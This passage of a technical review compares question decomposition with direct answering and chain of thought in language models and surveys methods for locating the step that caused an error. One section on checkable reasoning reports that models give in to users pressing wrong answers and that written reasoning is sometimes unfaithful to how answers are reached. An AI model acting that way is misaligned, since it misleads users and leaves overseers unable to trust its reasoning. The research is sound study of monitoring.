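*Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* counted both kinds of change for BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images. A model wrote one sub-question, BLIP-2 answered it, and BLIP-2 then answered the original question again with the sub-question and sub-answer in its prompt. The correction rate is the share of wrong direct answers that became right. The induction rate is the share of right direct answers that became wrong. These rates have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net effect. If e is the share of questions that the model gets wrong directly, then

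net effect = e × correction rate − (1 − e) × induction rate

The table applies this formula to the larger BLIP-2 model when it wrote its own sub-questions.

| Dataset | Wrong directly | Correction rate | Induction rate | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (everyday images) | 47.0% | 14.1% | 26.4% | −7.3 points |
| OK-VQA (everyday images) | 60.3% | 13.5% | 25.1% | −1.8 points |
| ArtVQA (art) | 83.2% | 10.6% | 21.0% | +5.3 points |
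| SLAKE (medical images) | 77.4% | 20.7% | 30.4% | +9.1 points |

In every row, the share of right answers that splitting made wrong (the induction rate) is higher than the share of wrong answers it made right (the correction rate). Splitting still helped with art and medical images, because BLIP-2 answered few of those questions correctly when asked directly.

The study then split only the questions where BLIP-2 gave its direct answer a low probability. On A-OKVQA, splitting the least confident 25% turned the loss into a gain of 1.9 points. This gain comes from the threshold that worked best on the test questions, so a system that set its threshold in advance would probably gain less.

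A sub-question can correct an error without being a good question. The smallest models often wrote gibberish, yet their sub-questions sometimes corrected more errors than those of larger models. On a yes/no test of whether a caption fits an image, sub-questions from a model with 250 million parameters raised BLIP-2's accuracy from 46.5% to 68.6%. When there are only two possible answers, anything that makes the model change a wrong answer gives the right one.

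Another experiment used sub-questions written by people. BLIP-2 answered 79.1% of questions correctly when asked directly and 89.8% when also given the sub-questions with human answers. It scored 84.1% when given the sub-questions without answers and 83.9% when it answered them itself, so its own answers added nothing to the benefit of reading the sub-questions.

### Nine models with gold plans

Madhwal and colleagues had nine models answer 1,433 questions from six datasets, working from memory. They tested each model in three ways: by asking the question directly, by giving the whole gold plan in one call, and by using separate, isolated calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer matched the gold one.

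The table shows accuracy on two of the datasets when the question was asked directly, and the change in percentage points when the steps ran in separate calls. The last two columns show the average change over all six datasets.

| Model | Bamboogle, direct | Change, separate calls | MuSiQue, direct | Change, separate calls | Average change, one call | Average change, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
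| Mistral 7B | 15.6% | +21.0 | 12.8% | +0.7 | +10.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.2% | +20.6 | 11.7% | +3.6 | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | +26.7 | 9.2% | +7.2 | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.7% | +25.2 | 16.0% | +3.9 | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.7% | +29.3 | 23.0% | +3.2 | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5% | +22.8 | 24.5% | +6.7 | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.7% | −3.2 | 37.2% | −1.4 | −3.0 | −3.3 |
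| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | +1.5 | 47.5% | −2.0 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | +2.4 | 53.9% | −7.8 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Bamboogle has only 123 questions, so Qwen2.5 72B's gain of 29.3 points means 36 more correct answers. GPT-5.1's loss of 7.8 points on MuSiQue means 22 fewer correct answers out of 282.

For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost all of the loss occurred when the plan was split across separate calls. Both models did about as well with the whole plan in one call as they did answering directly. The loss therefore probably comes from isolating the contexts, or from restricting the final call to the chain of sub-answers, rather than from the plan itself.

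Madhwal and colleagues suggest that a written plan adds little for frontier models because they have already learned to carry out the steps internally. But the direct prompt also asked for a one-line answer and told the models not to show their reasoning. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort, so it could still reason privately before it replied. A model without private reasoning could write down intermediate facts only when it was given the plan. Some of the smaller models' gain may therefore come from writing anything at all before the answer. The one-call version also included solved examples, which the direct prompt lacked.

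Meng and colleagues partly answer this objection with a comparison on their full set of questions, not only the failures described earlier. Having the model answer the sub-questions first worked substantially better than telling it to think step by step.

Both studies used gold plans, which makes splitting look better than it would in most real systems, which write their own plans. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B write plans, checked 120 by hand and found 103 (86%) valid. They expect weaker models, which gain most from a good plan, to be less able to write one.

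### Shortcuts and scaffolding

Madhwal and colleagues hypothesise that splitting hurts when the model reaches the right direct answer without having learned the intermediate facts, because a plan that requires those facts leads it to a wrong answer (the shortcut hypothesis). They hypothesise that splitting helps when the model has learned the facts but fails to organise them without a plan (the scaffolding hypothesis).

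Scaffolding helped with a question about how many more career home runs the player with the highest slugging percentage in 1954 hit than the first African American in the major leagues did. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered 142. With the plan, it named Willie Mays (660) and Jackie Robinson (141) and correctly answered 519.

The example of a shortcut is less convincing. Asked directly for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the Wilshire Grand Center. With the plan, it identified California and then named the Salesforce Tower. The Wilshire Grand Center is taller only because of its spire, so the different answers may only reflect the model's uncertainty about which building counts as the tallest. Chance can also explain some corrections. Asked directly, GPT-5.1 said the first Starbucks opened on 31 March 1971.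 With the plan, it gave the gold answer, 30 March, but the plan only told it to identify Starbucks first, which does not help with the date.

When GPT-5.1's one-call plan and direct answering gave different answers, the plan was right in 15.3% of cases and direct answering in 17.6%. Both were wrong in the other 67.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were almost the same. These figures do not fully match the accuracy results, so they are approximate, but most disagreements clearly involved questions that the model could not answer either way.

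### Disagreement as a reason to abstain

Disagreement between the direct answer and the answer reached through sub-questions is a useful warning even when splitting does not improve accuracy. In disagreement-based abstention, the system asks the question both ways. If the two final answers differ in meaning, it replies "I don't know". Otherwise it returns the direct answer.

GPT-5.1, for example, answered 19 of Bamboogle's 123 questions wrongly when asked directly. The published rates imply that its direct and one-call answers disagreed on 14 questions, and that the direct answer was wrong on 12 of them. Abstaining on all 14 would raise accuracy from 84.6% on the full set to 93.6% on the remaining 109 questions, but it would also discard two right answers.

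The table compares this method with asking the model "Are you sure?" after its direct answer. The scores are GPT-5.1's F1 for detecting wrong direct answers. In the last column, the system abstains if the model expresses doubt in reply to the follow-up question or if there is a disagreement with the one-call answer.

| Dataset | "Are you sure?" | Disagreement, one call | Disagreement, separate calls | "Are you sure?" or one-call disagreement |
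|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| CRAG | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| FRAMES | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| MuSiQue | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The method can't detect an error that the model makes both times. On CRAG, it caught only 40% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers, and asking "Are you sure?" worked better.

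F1 scores are less informative for weak models. Qwen3 8B scored 0.93 on Bamboogle, but it answered 88% of those questions wrongly, so a system that refused every question would score about the same. AUROC is a better measure here. It is 0.5 for a method that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect method. Qwen3 8B's AUROC was 0.82, so disagreement helped identify its errors. For GPT-5.1, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 with the one-call plan.

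The check uses five to six times as many tokens as a direct answer. Asking directly seven times and counting how many answers agree uses slightly more. Averaged over three datasets, repeated asking did better than the one-call disagreement check for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.61, but worse for the three smaller models tested. For the strongest model, asking directly several times may be enough to detect uncertainty.

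### Comparisons with equal reasoning

Splitting a question normally takes more model calls and more written reasoning, so a gain may come from the extra reasoning instead of the split. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave splitting and asking directly the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes before its answer. In their main version of splitting, a planner divides the question into ordered steps, each step gets an equal share of that limit, and an aggregator writes the final answer.

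With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the results on 1,175 MuSiQue questions that each combine four facts were:

| Model | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Both right | Both wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 124 | 265 | 714 | −4.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 60 | 96 | 209 | 810 | −3.1 points |

If corrections and new errors were equally likely, imbalances this large would each occur less than 1% of the time. For Gemini, the split version also produced about twice as much reasoning within the limit, so a shortage of reasoning does not explain its losses. In 23 of the 124 new errors, the right answer appeared in the split version's reasoning but not in its final answer.

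A system that always chose the better of Gemini's two answers would be right on 39.2% of the questions, compared with 33.1% for the single call. The 72 corrections are useful only to a system that can tell them apart from the 124 new errors.

Tran and Kiela explain the advantage of a single call with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything available to a single call, and M the messages that the split system passes on. If M depends on Y only through C, then

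I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, a summary of C can't reveal more about the answer than C itself does. A perfect reader of C could always write M for itself and then do whatever the aggregator does.

The inequality shows that splitting is never necessary for an ideal model, but splitting may still help a real one. Real models can fail to use information in their input, and the inequality doesn't account for how much computation a single call can do.

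The thinking budget also affects which method does better. With only 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the split version averaged 36.4% across four models and two datasets, compared with 29.0% for the single call. With 1,000 tokens, the single call averaged 41.8% and the split version 37.9%. Larger budgets changed little.

Results from other tasks are mixed. In the text-to-SQL comparison described earlier, splitting never beat direct answering. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs and proofs that they are correct, did better with Gemini 3 when it split the work into subgoals. With GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, it did better with a single agent working in sequence. Splitting therefore does not always work less well with more capable models.

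### Less accuracy for reasoning that can be checked

Accuracy is only one reason to split a question. An overseer, meaning a person or program that checks a model's work, may also want written steps that the answer really depends on. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured both in 2023, using 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets:

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a mistake in the reasoning | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
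|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering with solved examples | 79.7% | Not applicable | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one shared context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in isolated contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering isolated sub-questions scored 2.1 points higher than answering the question directly, but 4.2 points lower than chain of thought.

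For the third column, the model rewrote the steps after each inserted mistake before it answered again. The researchers also cut the reasoning short at different points. With isolated sub-questions, the model needed more of the reasoning before it consistently gave its original answer, which is further evidence that it relied on the steps.

In the test shown in the last column, the user suggested a wrong answer. The isolated calls did not receive this suggestion, but the planning and final calls did, which may explain why accuracy still fell by 9.2 points. The 3.6-point loss mentioned earlier is an average over this test and another, in which the right answer to every solved example was option A. That pattern had little effect on any of the three methods with written reasoning.

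When questions came with a wrong suggestion, accuracy was about 72.6% for isolated sub-questions and 64.7% for chain of thought. If these figures held elsewhere, isolated sub-questions would be more accurate overall than chain of thought when more than about 35% of questions came with a wrong suggestion.

An overseer might prefer isolated sub-questions even when there are no misleading suggestions. If each method answers 1,000 questions, chain of thought makes 140 errors and isolated sub-questions make 182. Suppose that checking the written steps exposes 20% of the errors with chain of thought and 60% with isolated sub-questions. Then 112 errors go unnoticed with chain of thought and 73 with isolated sub-questions, though isolated sub-questions give 42 fewer right answers. These detection rates are invented, and nobody in this study checked how many errors a reader would find. If checking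 exposed the same share of errors with both methods, chain of thought would give more right answers and leave fewer errors unnoticed.

Checking whether a model's reasoning matches its answer is a poor substitute for checking each step. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images and text while a user pressed them towards a wrong answer. In most cases, the model gave in to the user in both its written reasoning and its answer, or in neither. The rate of giving in differed between reasoning and answers by only 1.39 percentage points on average after one turn, and by 0.77 over several turns. An overseer who looked for a mismatch would therefore miss most of the failures.

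### What the faithfulness tests leave open

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Answering each sub-question in an isolated call, without the original question, blocks the direct route for sub-answers. The call that combines the sub-answers usually includes the original question, so the direct route remains open there, even if the model is instructed to use only the written reasoning.

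Changing a step and checking whether the answer changes is an imperfect test of whether a model reaches its answer through its steps. A model that detects an inserted mistake and corrects it keeps its original answer, so it scores as less faithful than a model that follows the mistake. The 33.6% for isolated sub-questions therefore reflects both dependence on the steps and a failure to correct errors in them, which is a weakness in any system whose sub-answers are sometimes wrong.

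No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between isolated sub-questions and chain of thought on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer tests of chain of thought alone suggest that the old figures would change with the model and the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. They used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer this often:

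| Dataset | Accuracy without changes | Wrong answers after the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The datasets were altered in different ways, but further tests support difficulty as the main cause. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on hard arithmetic, while changed wording did so in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed the altered steps less often.

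The questions Radhakrishnan and colleagues used are probably easier for today's models than for the 2023 model. If reliance on written steps falls as questions get easier, today's models would ignore more of their chain of thought on the same questions. Jia and Mu did not test isolated sub-questions, so it is unknown whether these would keep their advantage.

Corruption tests may also measure where the answer is written. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-3B solutions to 300 school mathematics problems. Altering the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. The model was mostly copying the stated answer. In a related test, where correct working ended with a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to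 100% of cases, but Qwen 2.5-32B did so in only about 1%.

The last sub-answer in a plan often almost states the final answer, as "Berlin" does in the running example. Some of the sensitivity to mistakes in sub-questions could therefore come from the model copying the last sub-answer. Repeating the 2023 test with a plan that leaves the comparison to the aggregation call would show how much of the sensitivity comes from copying.

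Evidence on how training affects faithfulness is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though that study tested them only with suggested answers on one dataset. *RFEval* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, consistently lowered faithfulness when it followed training on examples. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), models that performed better were not reliably easier to monitor.

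### Where splitting still helps

Splitting is clearly better than asking directly when the input is too long for one call, as with the recursive approach described earlier. It can also help when the text fits but the model uses it poorly, as in the earlier test of looking up values in long lists.

Tran and Kiela tested the second situation by damaging the input to Qwen3-30B. The single call did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the split version was clearly better at 70%. The single call stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, so making the input harder does not always favour splitting. They did not test inputs too long for one call.

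Splitting can also help when searches can run side by side. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, under matched computational budgets. On financial analysis, a coordinator could send one agent to read company filings, another to follow the news and a third to assess the effects on the business. Average success rose from 34.9% with the single agent to 63.1% with the coordinated team, a relative gain of 80.8%.

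On a Minecraft planning task, where each action depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Average success fell from 56.8% to between 17.0% and 34.6%. In one case, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns. The team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although the lookup was immediate and every agent could already see the inventory.

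Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their own results on financial analysis, however, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone and 79% in teams with a coordinator. The statistical model behind the threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on new configurations, so the structure of the task is probably a better guide to whether a team will help than a fixed cut-off.

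*MiroFlow* (2026) found a similar difference between tasks. Several agents generally did better than one on samples of difficult web searches and exam questions, but a single agent did better on GAIA, a set of tasks whose steps depend more on one another. In one failure, an agent misread a low-resolution image and passed its conclusion to the next agent, which accepted it because it didn't have the details to check it.

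Splitting can also save time without improving accuracy. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested agents that operate computer programs through their windows and menus. For tasks with independent parts, the full sequence of steps was about 2.2 times as long as the longest chain that had to run in order. For tasks with dependent steps, the ratio was about 1.1. Success rates were similar for both, at 46% to 48%.

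## Finding the step that caused the error

An error often becomes visible at a later step than the one where it began. Suppose the four-step plan in the running example returns the six founders, then Bonn as Germany's capital, then Bonn's latitude, and finally "the Netherlands". The answers to steps 3 and 4 differ from their gold values, but both steps handled their inputs correctly. Step 2 is the root-cause step, the first to give a wrong answer even though everything it received was correct. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, define it almost the same way, as the first step with a wrong answer whose inputs from earlier steps are all correct.

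A developer can look for this step in three ways:

| Method | What the developer does | Result in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Gold replacement | Replaces step 2's output with the six correct capitals and reruns steps 3 and 4 | The answer becomes "Germany" |
| Labelling | Reads the recorded inputs and outputs and marks each step right or wrong | Step 2 is the first wrong step |
| Uncertainty ranking | Runs each step ten times and looks for the one whose answers vary most | Step 2 returns Bonn six times and Berlin four times, while the other steps hardly vary |

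Only gold replacement tests whether repairing a step would change the final answer, but it needs a correct output for that step. Labelling needs no rerun, and a person who reads the run can also describe the kind of mistake. Uncertainty ranking needs neither correct outputs nor a reader, but it finds steps the model is unsure about, and these may be correct.

### Gold replacement and the order of replacement

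Replacing step 3's output with the gold latitudes would also change the answer to "Germany", because it removes the effect of the error in step 2. The developer therefore has to look for the earliest step whose replacement corrects the answer. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to define the decisive error in a failed run.

The last stage needs a different test because its gold output is the right answer. For example, a careful person could combine the same sub-answers that the stage received.

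When a run has two faults, the stage that gets blamed can depend on which one the developer replaces first. In run 1 below, step 2 returns Bonn for Germany and the last call names a city instead of a country. In run 2, step 2 returns both Berlin and Bonn for Germany, and the last call keeps Bonn.

| Change | Answer in run 1 | Answer in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Amsterdam | The Netherlands |
| Correct capitals | Berlin | Germany |
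| Careful person combines the sub-answers | The Netherlands | Germany |
| Both | Germany | Germany |

In run 1, both changes are needed to correct the error, so whichever comes second appears to correct it. In run 2, either change is enough, so whichever comes first appears to correct it. A developer can avoid this dependence on order by averaging each change's effect over all possible orders, which attributes half of the error to each stage in both runs. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Computing it requires testing every combination of replaced stages, or 16 combinations for a plan with four stages.

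### Ought's case studies

In 2023, Reppert and colleagues at Ought used gold replacement and recorded runs to improve programs that answer questions about medical trials. They used text-davinci-002, a GPT-3-generation model, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but their diagnosis is still an unusually clear example of tracing an error to the step that caused it.

One task was to report adherence, meaning how well the participants in each group of a trial had followed their treatment. In the baseline program, a small ranking model selected one paragraph of the paper, and the language model then answered from that paragraph or replied that the paragraph did not mention the answer.

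The baseline was right for 53% of 135 groups. Of its 64 wrong answers, 51 were false replies of "not mentioned". In all 51 cases, the selected paragraph did not contain the answer, so the answering stage had responded correctly to the wrong paragraph. When the researchers replaced the selected paragraphs with the right ones, accuracy rose to 77%. The other 23% were wrong even with the right paragraphs, so those errors came from the answering stage.

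With the right paragraphs, accuracy rose to 77%, a net gain of about 33 answers. Correcting all 51 false replies would have raised it to 90%, so paragraph selection cannot have been the only fault in all of them. At least 18 of the 51 cases also had a fault in the answering stage, unless the right paragraphs made some correct answers wrong.

The order of replacement therefore matters here too. Ought did not test a perfect answering stage with the original paragraphs. Such a stage could not have corrected the 51 false replies, but suppose it had corrected the other 13 errors. The blame would then divide as follows:

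| Stage replaced first | Errors blamed on selection | Errors blamed on answering |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 33 | 31 |
| Answering | 51 | 13 |

The answering stage is responsible for 48% of the errors in one order and 20% in the other, although the runs are the same.

Gold replacement also shows only how much a perfect stage would help. The better selection method that Ought built raised accuracy to 61%, well short of 77%. Adding solved examples to the answering prompt then raised it to 70%. False replies of "not mentioned" fell from 51 to 18, but the program more often reported adherence for groups where the paper gave none (12 cases, up from 6) and included irrelevant information (6 cases, up from 1).

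Another task was to decide whether a trial had used a placebo. The baseline was right for 71% of 48 trials. In all 14 errors, it missed a placebo because the selection stage did not find the clearest evidence. Ought replaced the baseline with a program with two branches. One branch listed the groups in the trial and judged whether any received a placebo. The other asked about each paragraph separately and combined the replies. With both branches, accuracy rose to 98%.

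The recorded runs showed that almost all the improvement came from the paragraph branch, although the score alone suggests that the whole design worked. Whenever the other branch tentatively found a placebo group, a later step flagged that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, and the branch returned "unclear". The researchers found this with ICE, a tool they had built that records every call's inputs and outputs and displays them as a tree.

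A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was right for 94% of the trials, only two fewer than the new program. It did much worse at describing the placebo, with 10% accuracy against the program's 65%.

### Removing the gold material in stages

Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach, giving models almost everything and then removing gold material. They tested nine models on 2,417 questions from MuSiQue. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, some of them irrelevant.

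| Setting | Gold material the model receives | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sub-questions, sub-answers and the paragraphs that support them | The links between steps |
| B | Sub-questions | Sub-answers, supporting paragraphs and links |
| C | None | The whole plan, with sub-answers, supporting paragraphs and links |

The next table gives each model's most common fault in each setting and the share of plans that had it. A "shortcut" replaces a needed link with a direct link to a later step, often the final one. "Evidence" means the paragraphs the model cited as support.

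| Model | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No link to final step, 45.7% | Mixed faults, 35.0% | Wrong links, 37.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | No link to final step, 46.5% | Wrong answer and evidence, 40.7% | Too few steps, 38.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | Shortcut, 7.1% | Wrong answer and evidence, 34.0% | Too few steps, 33.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | Shortcut, 3.2% | Wrong answer and evidence, 30.2% | Wrong links, 19.5% |
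| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | Shortcut, 1.8% | Wrong answer and evidence, 25.9% | Too few steps, 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Shortcut, 19.2% | Wrong answer and evidence, 23.7% | Too few steps, 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Shortcut, 1.9% | Wrong answer and evidence, 24.5% | Too few steps, 20.9% |
| GPT-5 | Shortcut, 2.8% | Wrong answer and evidence, 24.2% | Wrong links, 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shortcut, 1.3% | Wrong answer and evidence, 18.6% | Wrong evidence, 18.7% |

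The most common error changes from wrong links to wrong sub-answers, and then to a faulty decomposition. In setting C, the most common error for eight of the nine models was writing too few steps or linking their own steps wrongly. The stronger models almost never made mistakes when linking a finished set of steps, so a developer using one would gain little from improving that skill alone.

Part of this shift follows from the design of the test. In setting A, the links were the only thing a model could get wrong. In setting C, no fault category covers wrong sub-answers, so they could not rank first even if they were common. The results show what becomes difficult as the model has to do more, but not which stage causes most wrong final answers in a complete system.

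The high figures for the two 8B models in setting A have a different cause, which counting errors alone would not have revealed. The prompt's example of the output format linked nothing to the final step, and the small models copied it. When Liu and colleagues changed the example to use neutral names and include a link to the final step, the share of plans with disconnected steps fell from 47.2% to 1.3% for Qwen3 8B and from 47.4% to 4.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

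Skill at linking steps is also a poor guide to skill at answering them. In setting B, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.981 for links but only 0.468 for sub-answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored lower on links (0.909) but higher on sub-answers (0.625). The scoring may explain some of this, because it counts words shared with the gold answer and gives a correct answer a lower score if it is longer than the gold answer.

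Questions that combined more facts were harder in setting C. Llama 3.1 70B recovered 78% of the gold links for questions with two facts and 34% for questions with four. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate fell less, from 92% to 81%.

### Ranking steps by uncertainty

Liu and colleagues also used repeated sampling to estimate how confident Llama 3.1 70B was at each step. Given the gold sub-questions and links, their program runs every step ten times for each combination of earlier answers that the step may receive. It treats the share of runs that give a particular answer as that answer's probability. The probability of a final answer y is then

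p(y) = Σ Π p(aᵢ | answers that step i receives)

The product multiplies the probabilities along one possible run of the plan, and the sum adds these products for all the runs that end in y. In the example above, step 2 returns Bonn with probability 0.6 and Berlin with probability 0.4. Suppose the remaining steps lead from Berlin to "Germany" every time, and from Bonn to "the Netherlands" 90% of the time and to "Germany" 10% of the time. The probability of "the Netherlands" is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and that of "Germany" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. The program wrongly answers "the Netherlands", but its low confidence at step 2 suggests that the error began there.

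For questions with a wrong final answer, Liu and colleagues ranked the steps by confidence, lowest first. The step that caused the error came first in 70.0% of cases. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.836, an average that counts first place as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on.

These questions have only two to four steps before the final one, so a random ranking would put the root-cause step first about 40% of the time and have a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.65. The method is clearly better than chance, but it has not been tested on finding one faulty step among dozens. A stricter test would compare it with always blaming the first step. The method also takes a lot of computation, with an average of 41 sampled answers per question.

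The calculation depends on correct links. Liu and colleagues kept the gold sub-questions but replaced the gold links with ones that Llama 3.1 70B had written in setting A. They looked at 446 questions where these links formed a valid plan but differed from the gold ones. The F1 score of the final answers fell by 5.8 points, from 65.7 to 59.9, when a program used the links to decide which values each step received, but by 0.2 points when the links appeared only as text in a prompt.

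All 446 plans had passed a check for nonexistent steps, cycles and steps that lead nowhere, so the check could not have prevented this loss. The average loss over all questions would be much smaller, because the model's links exactly matched the gold links for 78% of them.

Uncertainty ranking can't find a mistake that the model makes confidently. If the first step returns "West Germany", the second may return Bonn ten times out of ten. The latitude step may then seem less certain only because its answers differ in the last decimal place. In Liu and colleagues' main test, 11% of all questions had a wrong final answer with at least 90% confidence.

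Another approach uses the probability the model assigns to the text of each step, which avoids running the steps repeatedly. *ReCast* (2026) describes one such system, MASPrism, which combines these probabilities with information about the model's attention. But *ReCast* reports that existing representations of steps separate faulty steps from sound ones only to a limited degree, and proposes training a better representation.

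### Labelling recorded runs

Most work on labelling is about multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents with different roles exchange messages. An agent is like a stage of a decomposition, but it may act many times in one run.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in these systems, based on a close analysis of 150 recorded runs. They fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. The researchers also released more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. Such labels help a developer see which problems recur, but they don't identify the step where a failure began.

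Zhang and colleagues had people identify the responsible agent and the decisive step in failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The labelling took about 84 hours, and the labellers were unsure about 15% to 30% of their decisions. The team then tested language models on the same task. The models read the whole run at once, read it step by step, or repeatedly halved the section to search. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

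Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because a run usually has far fewer agents than steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the right agent but the wrong message from that agent. Papers in this field use "step accuracy" to mean the share of failures for which a method finds the right step, not how often the steps themselves are right.

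Newer methods do considerably better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) first narrows down the steps that could be at fault, which raised the share of correctly located steps by 8.1 points for its best method. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, check how each step uses the information it receives:

1. A model estimates which earlier steps each step depends on.
2. For up to two likely sources per step, the model judges whether the step used the source properly, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.
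3. The model reads the whole run together with these judgements and chooses the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one that it has not flagged.

In one of their examples, the task is to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A record of which component passed what to which would link the wrong answer to both the program and the agent. Only comparing the agent's message with the program's output shows that the agent introduced Quincy.

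Guo and colleagues tested the method on 1,228 failed runs in five sets. Depending on the set, it found the decisive step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model did when it just read the whole run. In some of the runs, researchers had inserted an error, so the right label is certain, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

When Guo and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, information about dependencies alone had mixed effects, but adding the judgements from stage 2 raised the share of correctly located steps by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs. A plan with placeholders already records which step uses which answer, so stage 1 would mostly be unnecessary.

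Finding the critical step remains difficult in long runs by agents that write software or operate computers. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses evidence to identify possible errors in such runs and classifies what became of them. It found the critical step in 34.1% of cases on average, compared with 25.7% when the same model simply read the run.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six large models look for the first mistake in runs that people had labelled. Even the best model found it in fewer than a third of the runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. The six included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

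| Source | Kind of run | Right step | Right agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Multi-agent | 14.2% | 53.5% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | Multi-agent | 50.0% | 72.3% |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Long agent runs | 34.1% | Not given |
| Rahman and colleagues, best of six models | Software | 26.8% | Not given |
| Rahman and colleagues, best of six models | Computer use | 32.3% | Not given |

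The rows cover different runs and models, so they do not rank the methods.

Training on labelled runs seems to help more than using a larger model. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on their labels, and it was better at finding the first mistake than the six large models. But labels are expensive. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that most methods need either labelled steps or a lot of computation for each run, and proposes learning from failed runs without step labels.

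A plan of four or five sub-questions should be easier to diagnose than a run with a hundred actions, because it has fewer steps and explicit links between them. This advantage shrinks when a plan repeats a step for every item in a long list, as many *MoNaCo* plans do.

### The limits of scoring single steps

Counting wrong steps can point to the wrong cause. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning.

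A wrong step may also do no lasting harm. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Other runs failed without any single decisive mistake, so they have no root-cause step to find.

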